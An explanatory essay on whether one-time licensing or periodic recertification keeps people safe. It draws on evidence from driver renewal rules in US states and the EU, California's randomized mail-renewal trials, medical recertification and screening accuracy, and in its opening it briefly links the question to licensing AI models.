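# One-Time Licensing and Periodic Recertification: Drivers, Pilots, Reactor Operators, Physicians and AI Models

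## What a license tests and what can change afterward

A license is legal permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as driving on a public road, flying passengers, prescribing drugs or running a nuclear reactor. Governments usually make people pass a test before granting one. A certification is an organization's statement that a person or product met a standard, and the law may or may not require it. Whether a job requires a license can vary from place to place. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016), a dietitian needs a state license to work in Florida but not in New Jersey.

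Most licenses and certifications expire. For its surveys, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines both as time-limited credentials that the holder must renew. Renewal extends a license that is about to expire and may require only a form and a fee. Recertification is renewal that requires the holder to show competence again. Most American drivers renew many times but never recertify. They take one road test, often as teenagers, and drive for the rest of their lives without taking another. This is one-time licensing, in which the authority tests competence at entry and again only if something goes wrong. Airline pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, take tests throughout their careers.

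Whether passing a test once justifies years of permission depends on how quickly the facts that justified the pass change, and on whether another test would detect the change at a tolerable burden. Proposals to license the most capable AI models raise the same question over a shorter period, because a developer can alter a model within weeks of testing it.

### How an entry test stops being informative

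A common worry is skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. None had practiced for more than an hour since. On the same task, their median error count had risen from 42 to 56 and their median time from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes. When they tried again after a five-minute break, they regained their old speed, but the quality of their work did not fully recover. An unannounced retest may therefore partly measure the lack of a warm-up. The students were also beginners, who probably lose more skill than experienced surgeons do.

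A license holder's health can change while their skill stays intact. A driver who easily read the number plate in the driving test at 18 may have cataracts at 75 without noticing. *Poor driver eyesight putting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at risk* (College of Optometrists, 2026) reports that more than 400 crashes a year in the UK are linked to drivers' poor eyesight.

A job can change after a license is issued, even if the holder's abilities don't. A pharmacist who qualified in 1990 passed an exam that covered none of the drugs approved since. In *Common Myths*, the Institute for Credentialing Excellence argues for periodic testing of health practitioners because knowledge becomes obsolete as well as fading. The institute represents organizations that run such tests, so it has a stake in the answer, but its point about obsolescence is hard to dispute.

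When a license or certificate applies to a machine, someone can alter the machine afterward. If a car passes inspection in March and its owner fits different brakes in April, the certificate no longer describes the car accurately, even though the inspection was recent.

The last problem is that the test may never have predicted safety well. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* (Anstey, Eramudugolla and colleagues, 2020) reports on 560 Australian drivers aged 63 and over who took a set of short off-road tests, then drove for 50 minutes in a dual-control car with an instructor and an occupational therapist who did not know the test results. A 14-question test of road rules, much like those many licensing offices use, identified only 29.5% of the drivers whom the therapist rated unsafe, so repeating such a test every year would not fix the problem.

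Even that comparison doesn't measure crashes, because it used another driving test as the standard. *Systematic screening for unsafe driving due to medical conditions* separates three things a test might detect: a medical condition, the unsafe driving it causes, and the real risk of a collision. An eye chart can be excellent at detecting poor eyesight and still be of little use in predicting who will crash.

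### What a regime can do after entry

A full retest is one tool among several, and usually the most expensive.

- Expiry without a test. The license lapses and the holder applies again. Under a European directive described in *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required by law*, driving licenses issued since January 2013 run for 10 or 15 years. Expiry on its own shows nothing about competence, but it gives the authority a regular occasion to look at the holder.
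- Screening, meaning a short check for a condition that may impair performance, as distinct from a test of the skill itself. The UK government reportedly plans compulsory eye checks for drivers from age 70. It had not published the details by the time of IBTimes UK's *Association of Optometrists, Drivers Aged Over 70 Support Reported UK Elderly Driver* (2026).
- A recency requirement, which obliges the holder to have done the activity recently in order to keep doing it. Australian health regulators use these rules alongside standards for entry education and continuing development. How long an absence should trigger a reassessment is unsettled: Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reviewed 12 studies and found no consensus. They also describe an older American study of 62 physicians returning to practice,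 of whom only 15 were ready to resume with little or no further education.
- Periodic retests of the skill, in whole or in part. For microsurgery, Schildt and colleagues suggest a standard bench test at fixed intervals, with refresher training for anyone who falls below a set mark.
- Continuing education, usually counted in hours or credits. It can bring new knowledge to people who would not have looked for it, but attendance is weak proof of competence. Certifying bodies differ widely in what they demand, even within one profession, and ANSI's *The Link Between Recertification and Competency*, from the body that coordinates American standards, calls for more evidence that the demands work.
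- Monitoring on the job, through supervisors, complaint files or recorded data. This looks at real performance and needs no proxy for it, though some warnings arrive only after somebody has come to harm.
- Event-triggered re-examination, a retest that the authority orders because of an accident, violation, medical report or change, and not because time has passed. In Iowa, police officers, physicians and licensing staff can all refer a driver for review. Researchers at the University of Iowa (2025) found that referrals from licensing staff more often ended in restrictions on the license, while those from police and physicians more often ended in its denial.

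Most regimes combine several of these. *Association Between Older Drivers' Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan* describes a system in which drivers take lessons at renewal from age 70, and also a cognitive assessment from 75. A driver of 75 or over who goes the wrong way down a road or ignores a signal must take a cognitive assessment straight away and a road test at the next renewal. Combined measures are hard to evaluate, because a change in accidents after a reform could come from any part of the package.

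### Four ways a retest can affect safety

Retesting is meant to remove unsafe license holders. From 1999 to 2006, New Zealand required everyone aged 80 or over to pass a road test of about 20 minutes every two years, and about 5% of those who sought a license failed. Keall and Woodbury (2014), in *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers*, cite earlier work showing that results on the test were related to crash risk. Each failed attempt was associated with 33% higher odds of a crash over the next two years, after allowing for age and several other factors.

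A retest also makes people study or practice, including people who would have passed anyway. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* describes a group of trainees in keyhole surgery who were asked not to practice between tests. Most rehearsed the stitching task despite the request, 17 before the three-month test and 18 before the six-month one. The rehearsals were short, with a median of two runs, and the group's skills still declined. A retest that prompts cramming may improve safety less than one that prompts regular practice.

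Some holders give up the license without taking the test. Older New Zealanders found the road test very stressful and often named it as a reason for stopping, though nobody knows how many never applied. This group apparently can be much larger than the group the test removes. In the first six months of a stricter cognitive screening policy in Japan, the police revoked 674 licenses, while thousands of drivers surrendered theirs voluntarily. Haruhiko Inada, the epidemiologist who led a study of the policy, says in Streetsblog USA's *Study: Cognitive Screenings for Aging Drivers Cut Some Crashes* (2023) that it is still unclear whether the revocations produced the fall in crashes. Voluntary surrender improves safety if the drivers who quit are unsafe, but if they are merely anxious, they lose mobility for little gain.

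Finally, a retest pushes people toward other activities, perhaps riskier ones. An older person who stops driving still has to reach the shops, and may go by bicycle, without the protection of a car. Anu Siren, a gerontologist, reported in 2012 that deaths among older people outside cars rose after Denmark introduced cognitive screening for older drivers. Commenting on the Japanese study in The Hospitalist, Siren also pointed out that it counted collisions per head of population, so the rate would fall if older people drove less, even if each remaining driver were as dangerous as before. To find out whether a retest improved safety, a regulator has to count crashes per driver or per mile, as well as injuries among people who no longer drive.

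In New Zealand, the net effect of road-testing older drivers appears to have been small. Keall and Woodbury found no sudden change in casualties from crashes involving drivers over 80 when the test began or when it ended, nor in how much older people drove or walked. One explanation they offer is that the test directly affected only a small group, who probably already drove less than average. Their travel surveys included few people over 80, so they could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

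### The same test in two groups

A test can identify risky people and still be a poor way to sort a whole population. In an invented example, 10,000 people hold a license and 2% of them, or 200, are unsafe. A retest catches 80% of the unsafe holders and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Another 10,000 people, of whom 20% are unsafe, take the same test.

| Invented example | 2% unsafe | 20% unsafe |
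| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe holders | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe holders who fail | 160 | 1,600 |
| Safe holders who fail | 980 | 800 |
| Share of failures who are unsafe | 14% | 67% |
| Unsafe holders who pass | 40 | 400 |

The same test fails about six safe people for every unsafe one in the first group, but only one safe person for every two unsafe ones in the second. Safe people so outnumber unsafe people in the first group that wrongly failing 10% of them produces far more failures than correctly failing the unsafe people does.

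This is the main argument for retesting only people with some prior sign of trouble, such as a violation or a diagnosis. It isn't decisive, because the consequences of errors matter too. A regulator might readily accept the 14% where one unsafe holder could kill hundreds of people and a false failure means a day of extra training. The same figure looks much worse when a false failure leaves an 80-year-old in the countryside with no way to get to a doctor.

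Real tests perform much like the invented one. In the Australian study, 68 of the 560 drivers (12.1%) were unsafe on the road. The best single screening test, a battery covering reaction time, perception of motion and balance, caught 77.1% of them and correctly cleared 82.1% of the safe drivers. Only a third of the drivers it flagged were unsafe. A different screening test did better among people with dementia, where unsafe driving is more common. *Comparison of assessments of fitness to drive for people with dementia* reports that 82% of those it flagged were unsafe in the sample used to develop it, and 62% in a second sample. Anstey and colleagues propose using the short tests to decide who should take a road test. A safe driver who is wrongly flagged would then spend an hour on a road test and keep the license.

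### Why people who recertify look safer

The easiest way to judge recertification, comparing people who complete it with people who don't, is badly misleading because of self-selection. People who keep up with requirements tend to be careful and well organized, and they might have had fewer accidents under any rules.

In 2000, the board that certifies American anesthesiologists stopped issuing permanent certificates and began issuing ones that lapse after ten years unless the holder completes a program of learning and testing. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Performance in a Maintenance of Certification Program and Disciplinary Actions*, compared the discipline records of doctors certified before and after the change. Among doctors with expiring certificates, those who missed the requirements faced disciplinary action against their medical licenses at 4.6 times the rate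 of those who met them. But the rate for everyone certified under the old rules was only 1.15 times the rate for everyone certified under the new ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.39. That range is consistent with a modest benefit from the program or none, but not with an effect near a factor of 4.6. Most of the larger gap presumably reflects differences between the doctors who met the requirements and those who didn't, rather than the effect of the program.

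A randomized trial removes the problem by letting chance decide who faces the requirement. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a health program among nearly 5,000 employees of a large employer. The people who chose to take part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the year before the program began. *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*, from the research network J-PAL, shows that comparing participants with non-participants would have suggested benefits that the randomized comparison did not find. Licensing authorities have rarely been willing to run such trials, but California did when it tried dropping renewal tests for some drivers.

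When researchers can't assign people to groups, they look for a natural experiment, a rule change or boundary that lets them compare similar groups under different rules. Examples include the anesthesiologists' switch in 2000 and the differing renewal laws of American states. The weakness is that other things change at the same time. New Zealand dropped its road test at the end of 2006, and from 2008 an economic crisis reduced travel across the country. Keall and Woodbury dealt with this by comparing drivers over 80 with drivers aged 70 to 79, who lived through the same downturn but had never had to take the test.

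## How US driver licensing works after the first road test

Each US state issues its own driver's licenses and sets its own renewal rules. The entry tests are similar across states and consist of an eye test, a written test of signs and road rules, and a road test with an examiner. States differ more in what they check after licensing.

### One driver in Illinois

Illinois is a useful example because it is stricter than most states. Suppose a girl there applies for a permit at 16. She passes an eye test and a written exam. *How to Get a Driver's License in Illinois* explains that she may then practice only under the supervision of a licensed adult who is at least 21 and has a year's driving experience. At 17 she passes the road test. The state's licensing statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Examination of applicants*, requires her to show "ordinary and reasonable control" of a car during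 the test.

After the first road test, an Illinois driver keeps her license by renewing it. According to Zutobi's *Illinois Driver's License Renewal*, a driving-school guide, the state invites drivers aged 22 to 74 with clean records to renew by mail, phone or online, but not twice in a row, so they visit an office every eight years. The statute requires every driver to be examined at least that often, but lets officials decide what the exam includes for people without traffic convictions. In practice, only drivers with convictions have to retake the written exam, according to Nolo, a publisher of legal guides.

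An Illinois driver who passed her first road test at 17 must start renewing in person at 79 and pass an eye test each time. At 87, under a law in effect since July 2026, she must also pass a road test. If she has kept a clean record, it will be her first in 70 years. Illinois is the only state that requires road tests based on age.

During those 70 years, nobody from the state watches her drive or asks what she knows about newer laws. Illinois has revised its written test in the meantime. The question pool must now cover driving near bicycles and what to do when approaching a stopped emergency vehicle. It may also include a question on the "Dutch Reach", which means opening a car door with the far hand so that the driver turns and sees any approaching cyclist. Drivers who passed decades ago and have no convictions may never see these questions.

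### What other states check

Utah gives drivers who must retake the written test, including those with suspensions or many citations, an easier version than beginners get. According to Utah Driver License Division's *Written Knowledge Test*, people who have never held a license take a closed-book test of 50 questions, while previously licensed drivers get 25 questions and may look up the answers. Few drivers have to retake the test. Utah Driver License Division's *Regular Driver License* lists the triggers at renewal as suspensions, a license that expired more than a year ago, and multiple citations, which in practice means more than six in eight years.

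A Utah license lasts eight years, and a driver can renew online every other time. The eye test takes place at the driver license office, so a driver under 65 with a clean record can go 16 years without an eye test.

Other states are stricter or looser than this. The table shows the rules in four of them for a 40-year-old with a clean record. It draws mainly on the state-by-state list in *What older drivers should know about renewing a driver's license* (Gusner, updated November 2025). Arizona's license length comes from AARP's *What 50-Plus Adults Need to Know About Renewing a Driver's License*.

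| State | License lasts | Eye test at renewal | Longest gap between office visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota | 4 years | Every time | 4 years |
| Arizona | 12 years | Every time | 12 years |
| Utah | 8 years | At office visits only | 16 years |
| Tennessee | 8 years | None | No limit listed |

Seven states require no eye test at renewal, 19 require one only from older drivers, and 24 and the District of Columbia test everyone at least periodically, according to Kiplinger's *Will You Have to Retake Your Driving Test?*, written before July 2026. Only six states make every driver renew in person. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the licensing agencies, recommends that all drivers renew in person and pass an eye test at least every four years. Very few states do this, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

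A spokesperson for one state told the Associated Press (2012) that examiners at an office may also order a road test if they spot a potential problem. Drivers who renew from a phone are not seen by an examiner and do not take the eye-chart test.

### Renewal has become easier

In the 1960s federal officials wanted states to retest drivers every four years. States have since generally loosened their renewal rules instead. Tefft (2014), in *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, compiled the rules of 46 states from 1986 to 2011. For drivers aged 40 to 54, the average license term grew from 4.1 to 5.7 years, and the number of states that required every renewal in person fell from 34 to 22. Two states gave everyone a knowledge test at each in-person renewal in 1986, and none did by 2011. A few states shortened license terms for some or all drivers.

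*Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 states from 2000 to 2019. Seven of them changed how long a license lasted or how often drivers had to appear in person, and all seven loosened the rules. In 2010, 10 of the 13 states gave drivers aged 40 to 54 an eye test at every in-person renewal. By 2019, only six did.

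Hamann and colleagues couldn't establish why, but they suggest cost, efficiency and demand from drivers. In an NHTSA example of the cost, drivers aged 65 and over hold 15% of a state's licenses, and the state cuts their renewal period from six years to three. The licensing agency's total workload rises by about 15%, not counting any extra tests. California again moved in the opposite direction with a law in July 2026. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs DMV modernization law, expands mobile driver's license access* (2026) presented the law as a way to streamline renewals and cut costs.

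Long license terms also delay policy changes. A new test at renewal reaches drivers only as their current licenses expire, so a rule adopted in Arizona today would take up to 12 years to reach everyone.

### What stands in for a retest

With so little routine testing, states rely on other ways of finding unsafe drivers, mainly points systems. California suspends a license when the driver collects four points in one year, six in two years or eight in three. A speeding ticket is worth one point. Because the points must fall close together to trigger a suspension, the system largely misses steady bad driving. A driver who got a speeding ticket every six months could collect 20 in a decade without a suspension for points.

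A suspension isn't always evidence of bad driving. *Right or Privilege?* (Pinski, 2022), a history of licensing in California, describes how suspension became an all-purpose means of enforcement, which officials have used to collect child support and unpaid fines. California stopped suspending licenses over unpaid traffic fines in 2017. Anyone who uses suspensions to measure danger has to separate drivers suspended over unpaid debts from those suspended for drunk driving.

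Licensing agencies can also order a retest because of a driver's record or health. California's renewal statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 12814*, already lets the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) give any applicant the full examination that a new driver takes, or a narrower one suited to the person's convictions, accidents or medical condition. Age alone isn't a sufficient reason for a retest.

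The agency relies on reports to learn about drivers' medical problems. Relatives and health professionals can refer a driver in any state, and a referral may lead to a road test. But most doctors have no duty to report. California requires them to report dementia, and a few states, including California, require them to report epilepsy, according to ElderLawAnswers, a legal information service. None of the 13 states that Hamann and colleagues studied had a mandatory reporting law. Doctors who report may lose the patient's trust, and a driver who lives alone and avoids doctors may go unnoticed until a police officer stops them.

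Insurers generally charge drivers more after a crash or a ticket, which gives people a financial reason to drive carefully. But unsafe drivers can stay on the road if they can pay the higher premium or are willing to drive uninsured. States often allow or require insurers to give discounts to drivers aged 55 and over who take a safety course.

The last substitute, graduated licensing, applies to new drivers. Teenagers first practice under supervision, then drive alone with limits on night trips and young passengers, and then get a full license. The limits usually lapse with age and a clean record, without a second road test. Crash rates among 16-year-olds have generally fallen where states adopted these rules, though the benefit for 18- and 19-year-olds is less clear. Because passing a road test is poor proof of safe driving, graduated licensing limits beginners' exposure to risk while they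 gain experience. It does not address drivers whose skills decline later in life.

### Drivers who keep their licenses after a fatal crash

The most serious criticism of this system is that it leaves licenses with people whose records show they are dangerous. In April 2025, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2025) began publishing "License to Kill", an investigation of California vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024 (vehicular manslaughter is killing someone through unlawful or negligent driving). Its reporters obtained DMV reports on about 2,600 of the drivers charged and found that about 1,000 had a valid license. The DMV had issued licenses to 150 of them less than a year after the fatal crash. Nearly 400 had since received a ticket or been in another collision, although the reports don't show who was at fault in the collisions.

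Most of these failures have little to do with competence, so they make a weak case for retesting. In five years, one driver in Yolo County got two citations for running red lights and two speeding tickets, and was found responsible for two collisions. A month after the last ticket, he drove through a stop sign at more than 100 miles an hour and killed a man who was on his way to work. He surely knew what a stop sign meant and how to brake for one, and he would probably have stopped if an examiner had been in the passenger seat.

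What failed was the response to his record, and CalMatters found several reasons why that happens:

- The penalties are light. A vehicular manslaughter conviction adds two points, the same as two speeding tickets.
- Officials don't use the discretion they have. The law requires a three-year loss of driving privileges after a felony conviction for vehicular manslaughter, but leaves most misdemeanor cases to the DMV. Nearly 200 drivers had a valid license and a misdemeanor conviction on file, with no suspension listed.
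- Convictions go missing. The Yolo County driver pleaded no contest to a felony in March 2024, but the conviction wasn't on his driving record, and the DMV issued him a license a month later. CalMatters found hundreds of similar gaps. In one case that the Pleasanton Weekly carried, a Los Angeles court had never reported the conviction to the DMV.

Some cases may also involve a lack of skill. One man was convicted of manslaughter over two crashes, in 2009 and 2020. Both times his vehicle drifted onto the shoulder, and in the second crash he overcorrected into oncoming traffic. A road test with some instruction might conceivably have helped him, though he was also speeding in the first crash. The DMV suspended his license after the second conviction, but police caught him driving before he had reported to jail. He got the license back in 2024.

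Chris Orrock, a spokesperson for the California DMV, told CalMatters that the agency follows the law and uses its authority "as mandated and as necessary". When the police report a fatal crash, DMV staff review the drivers who may be at fault and decide whether to suspend their licenses. These suspensions typically last about a year. Orrock said that drivers must have a chance to get their licenses back, and that California has no process for revoking a license permanently.

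The investigation started from drivers who had been charged over a death, so it can't show how many dangerous drivers the DMV stopped in time. It also doesn't cover most of the deaths on California's roads, which numbered nearly 40,000 over a decade according to Lewis and Hepler (2025), two of the reporters. But in the cases it does cover, the state usually had a far stronger warning than a failed eye test or a few wrong answers about road signs, and often did nothing about it.

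California's legislators responded with penalties and monitoring. California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* (2025) lists longer probation for people who kill someone while driving drunk and an extension of an ignition interlock program to 2033. Interlocks stop a car from starting if the driver's breath contains alcohol. The office of Assemblymember Petrie-Norris, who sponsored the extension, says they reduce repeat offenses by up to 70%, though this is an advocate's upper figure (Office of Assemblymember Petrie-Norris, 2025). Interlocks suit the problem because they check the driver at the start of each trip, when the danger arises, whereas the same person would be sober for a test in an office.

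### Commercial drivers

Truck and bus drivers face more checks than other drivers, mostly medical ones. Federal rules require most of those who cross state lines to carry a medical certificate, which a health examiner renews at least every two years. Illinois requires commercial drivers to repeat the road test at renewal only from age 75, so someone who passes at 25 can drive a heavy truck for 50 years without another road test.

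Drivers who change vehicles may have to retest sooner. Under Illinois rules in effect through 2022, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 92*, drivers had to take new written and road exams to move up to a different class of vehicle or add an endorsement, a permission for a special type of work. Drivers who arrived from another state with an equivalent license were exempt until they turned 75.

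Medical certificates don't cover reckless driving, and the gap in California's response extends to professional drivers. KQED's *They Killed People With Their Big Rigs. California Let Them Keep Driving* (2026), a follow-up by CalMatters, reports that nearly half of the commercial drivers it examined had a valid license after being charged with vehicular manslaughter.

### The European Union's 15-year license

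The European Union's new common rules, *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025), don't require ordinary drivers to repeat the road test either. Car and motorcycle licenses last 15 years, or 10 if they also serve as identity cards. Truck and bus licenses last five. Member countries may shorten the term for drivers aged 65 and over, and have until November 2028 to write the directive into national law.

The directive puts more weight on health than most American states do. According to the European Parliament's *Driving licences* (2025), drivers will have a medical check, including eye and cardiovascular tests, before their first license and at each renewal. But for car and motorcycle drivers, a country may replace the check with a self-assessment form or a system of its own. A form reveals only the conditions that drivers know about and admit. A driver may not have noticed a cataract, and one who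 fears losing the license has a reason to leave things out. In a country that chooses the form, a middle-aged driver could face less frequent outside checks than one in Minnesota.

Under the directive, new drivers face at least two years of probation with stricter rules or penalties for drunk driving, and their test will now cover blind spots, phone distraction and driver-assistance systems, which can steer or brake for the driver. Experienced drivers use the same systems, often in cars much newer than their licenses, but the directive only encourages refresher training for them.

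## The four-year retesting rule and California's trials of dropping renewal tests

The United States once had a driver licensing standard that would have made every driver retake a test on the rules of the road at least once every four years. The US Department of Transportation issued it, as Highway Safety Program Standard No. 5, under the Highway Safety Act of 1966. The standard required states to give this test and an eye test, but not to repeat the road test.

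Only 13 states met the knowledge-test requirement in 1979, according to *The Effectiveness of Written Driver Knowledge Tests* (Stoke, 1979). California, North Carolina and Virginia asked for waivers so they could find out whether the tests made anyone safer.

### What the waiver states found

In a 1974 act, North Carolina's legislature dropped the written and road tests for most drivers renewing a license and asked for yearly reports on the results. Drivers could skip the tests if they had no traffic conviction in the past four years and no condition that impaired their driving. Waller, Hall and Padgett evaluated the change in *The North Carolina Test Waiver Law* in 1977. They found that drivers with clean records did no worse without the tests, except for young drivers, who had more accidents. They recommended keeping the waiver for everyone aged 25 and over.

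Drivers with bad records also had more accidents after the change, although the law hadn't excused them from anything and the state had started giving the worst of them a road test. In a later review, *Renewal Licensing of Older Drivers*, Waller reports that the drivers given road tests went on to have worse records than similar drivers who had renewed without one shortly before the law changed. She found the same pattern in two California studies. Perhaps passing a road test makes some people overconfident. But the North Carolina groups renewed at different times and may have differed in other ways, so the result is weak evidence that road tests do harm.

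In an experiment between November 1975 and May 1976, Virginia officials assigned renewing drivers in rotation to four groups of 14,588. All four took the usual eye test. One group got nothing else, one received the driver's manual by mail, one received the manual and a test to complete at home, and one received the manual and took a test at the licensing office. The test had 20 multiple-choice questions, including one on what a flashing red light means.

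Stoke followed the drivers' records for two years and found no benefit from the tests. Of 759 statistical comparisons between groups and subgroups, 43 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 38. Most of the 43 involved people who had refused to take the test at home. They tended to have more minor convictions, which probably reflects the sort of person who refuses a test.

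The experiment has two weaknesses. Drivers who failed the test or refused to take it still got their licenses. The state had planned to make the test compulsory but gave up after complaints of discrimination and threats of lawsuits. The results can therefore show whether a manual and a test prompted useful study, but not whether a test would keep unsafe drivers off the road. Stoke also made separate comparisons between the control group and the drivers who passed, failed or refused. Drivers had sorted themselves into those categories, so these comparisons lost much of the advantage of assigning drivers by rotation.

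Even so, Stoke saw no case for spending about $773,000 a year on testing everyone, and recommended that the federal government drop the requirement. California's studies from the 1970s, which Stoke summarizes, mostly compared one kind of test with another. Neither a take-home test nor one that stressed safe driving over traffic law reduced accidents in the following six months.

### From standard to guideline

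The federal government eventually dropped the requirement, and Standard No. 5 became Guideline No. 5. NHTSA's *Highway Safety Program Guideline No. 5* (2009) sets out what states "should" do. While the agency was revising the guideline, the National Road Safety Foundation asked it to recommend periodic skills tests for drivers of all ages. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register's *Amendments to Highway Safety Program Guidelines* (2009) that the idea seemed reasonable on its face, but that it knew of no evidence of any safety benefit. It added only that states should retest "as appropriate".

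By then few states tested every driver who renewed. Waller counted eight jurisdictions with routine knowledge tests at renewal in the 1980s. Stamatiadis, Agent and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of Retesting in Kentucky's Driver License Process*, counted six. They also looked for research on which renewal period prevents the most crashes and found none, so little evidence supported the choice of four years either. In 2012 no state gave a full knowledge test to everyone who renewed, though North Carolina and Missouri still tested drivers on road signs.

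### California's first trial

More than 4 million of California's 17 million drivers used to visit an office each year for written and eye tests, according to *License extensions for clean-record drivers* (Kelsey, Janke and colleagues, 1986). The state wanted to cut costs and spare people the trip.

The California DMV had some reason for caution. In 1972 it had begun rewarding drivers who had a clean record for one year with a one-year license extension without tests. Harano and Hubert (1974), in *An Evaluation of California's "Good Driver" Incentive Program*, found that these drivers then had more collisions than similar drivers whom the agency hadn't contacted. Among drivers with three clean years, the increase wasn't statistically significant. One clean year seemed too short to identify a safe driver, and the legislature required four when it authorized new programs in 1978 and 1979.

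For the main trial, the DMV selected drivers under 70 with no accidents or convictions on file for four years. It randomly assigned them either to renew in the normal way or to be offered a four-year extension by mail. A parallel trial offered two-year extensions to drivers of any age with clean records.

Janke and Kelsey's *Traffic Safety Impact of the Extension of Driver Licenses by Mail* (1981) found no overall effect on accidents or convictions after 18 months. Drivers under 30 who were offered the four-year extension had more convictions, but those offered the two-year extension did not. Kelsey's *Extending Driver Licenses by Mail* (1983) again found no overall difference at 36 months, and the increase among drivers under 30 had disappeared.

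The 48-month results were less reassuring. In *License Extensions for Clean-Record Drivers*, Kelsey, Janke and colleagues (1985) reported 11% more accidents in the extension group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They put the probability that the program had done at least some harm at 0.76. Their best estimate was 13 extra accidents per 10,000 clean-record drivers over the four-year extension.

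Drivers over 70 showed the opposite pattern. Those who skipped the tests had significantly fewer accidents by the end of their two-year extensions. This may well be a fluke, since the researchers examined several age groups. The state still left older drivers out of the permanent program, but Janke and Kelsey say that decision was not based on a demonstrated effect on safety.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

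The result was not statistically significant because chance could easily have produced a gap of that size even if the extensions did nothing. But a harmful program might also have produced it. Some harm was about three times as likely as none, based on the researchers' own figures.

The 0.76 probability gives a rough range for the program's effect on accidents, assuming bell-shaped uncertainty and no prior opinion about the program. The best estimate is 11% more accidents, and the 95% range runs from about 20% fewer to about 40% more. A trial that uncertain would give a regulator almost no reason to call the program safe.

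However, the 11% figure is probably a misprint. Thirteen extra accidents per 10,000 drivers is an 11% increase only if those 10,000 drivers would otherwise have had about 118 accidents in four years, or one a year for every 340 drivers. In Virginia, by Stoke's figures, about one driver in 20 had an accident in 1973 alone. Drivers with clean records are safer than average, but surely not 17 times safer. An increase of 1.1% would fit much better, and the DMV's summary of the report calls the increase "slight".

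If the true figure is 1.1%, the same calculation gives a range from about 2% fewer accidents to 4% more. That range would rule out a large effect but would not prove there was none. In either case, a risk of 13 per 10,000 is tiny for one driver but amounts to 1,300 accidents for every million drivers who take the offer. Waller estimates the state's savings at close to $3 million a year, and drivers also saved time.

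### The second trial

California then tried a looser rule on a much larger group. Drivers under 70 now needed only two clean years, plus no major conviction or fatal accident in the past four. From October 1982 to October 1983, the DMV randomly assigned almost 500,000 of these drivers either to renew by mail or to come to an office and pass the eye and knowledge tests.

*The Effect of Renewal by Mail for Drivers* (Janke, 1989) followed the drivers for four years and found no significant overall difference in accidents or convictions. With so many drivers, a large harm would almost certainly have shown up.

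The exception was a small subgroup of drivers whose records looked clean when the DMV selected them because courts and police hadn't yet reported their recent violations or accidents. In this subgroup, those allowed to renew by mail had significantly more accidents than those who had to visit an office. Janke and Kelsey had found no such difference in a similar subgroup 18 months into the first trial, so this could be another fluke. But the result is plausible, because a recent violation or accident is a sign of higher risk. If the effect is real, the trial can't show whether the knowledge test, the eye test or simply having to face an official made the difference.

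Janke recommended continuing renewal by mail without expanding it. The state made the program permanent for drivers with two clean years, and later opened it to drivers with one point on their record, the penalty for a speeding ticket. The DMV never evaluated this expansion, although the newly eligible drivers were somewhat like the subgroup that had done worse. As of January 2025, the California Vehicle Code allowed two mail renewals in a row, each for five years, whereas the trial had measured the effects of skipping one set of tests over four years. The law lets the DMV's director end the program if it harms safety, but without a control group the agency would struggle to notice an increase of 1% or 2%.

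Janke also concluded that California needed better ways to assess drivers. If the state could drop its renewal tests for hundreds of thousands of people with no overall effect on accidents, the tests weren't preventing many accidents among those people.

### How far the results reach

California's trials are the best experiments on renewal testing for ordinary drivers. They make a good case against giving a short written test and an eye chart to every driver with a clean record, but they are much less informative about retesting in general.

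Neither trial involved a road test, so a driver who knew the rules and saw well but braked late or misjudged gaps in traffic would have gone undetected in either arm. The trials dropped the eye test and the knowledge test together, so they can't show the effect of each test alone.

The drivers also had clean records, and most were under 70, so there were probably few unsafe drivers among them for a test to find. Even if testing this group achieves nothing, it might still be worth testing drivers with several violations, as many states do.

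The results are also about 40 years old, from before drivers read messages on phones or relied on cars that could steer themselves. These newer risks don't make an old-fashioned test more useful, but a renewal test designed around them could perform differently from the one California dropped.

### Evidence since the trials

Some evidence suggests that a better test would do more. In the early 1970s North Carolina hired the Educational Testing Service, a specialist in exam design, to write its knowledge tests. Waller reports that drivers who scored at or below the median had 62% more accidents per self-reported mile than those who scored above it. This does not show that the tests prevented accidents, and excusing North Carolina drivers aged 25 and over with clean records from testing did no detectable harm. The most favorable result Waller cites comes from McKnight and Edwards, who found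 that well-designed manuals and tests on safe driving practices reduced accidents among renewing drivers.

*Should Oregon DMV Require a Knowledge Test at Renewal?* (Ross, 2012) found no research to support testing every driver at renewal and recommended against it. Robert Hagge, who managed research on driver competency at the California DMV, told Ross that his agency believed knowledge tests had safety value but had "not proven" it. He thought the tests helped mainly with negligent drivers and those with physical or mental limitations. The agency was planning a study that would excuse some drivers who normally had to take the test, including people with suspensions and people aged 70 and over, and compare their later records with those of drivers who took it. The study would have covered the groups that the 1980s trials left out.

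California has since dropped the written renewal test for most drivers aged 70 and over without citing any such study. In California DMV's *Written Knowledge Test Requirement Eliminated for Most California Driver's License Renewals* (2024), the agency's director, Steve Gordon, said that testing everyone that age had been a policy, not a legal requirement, and that ending it would improve customer service. The Los Angeles Times' *DMV dumps license renewal tests for most drivers 70 and older* (2024) reported that the decision followed months of complaints about technical glitches and irrelevant questions. Older drivers must still visit an office for an eye test, and those with a recent drunk-driving suspension, several accidents or more than one recent point must still take the written test.

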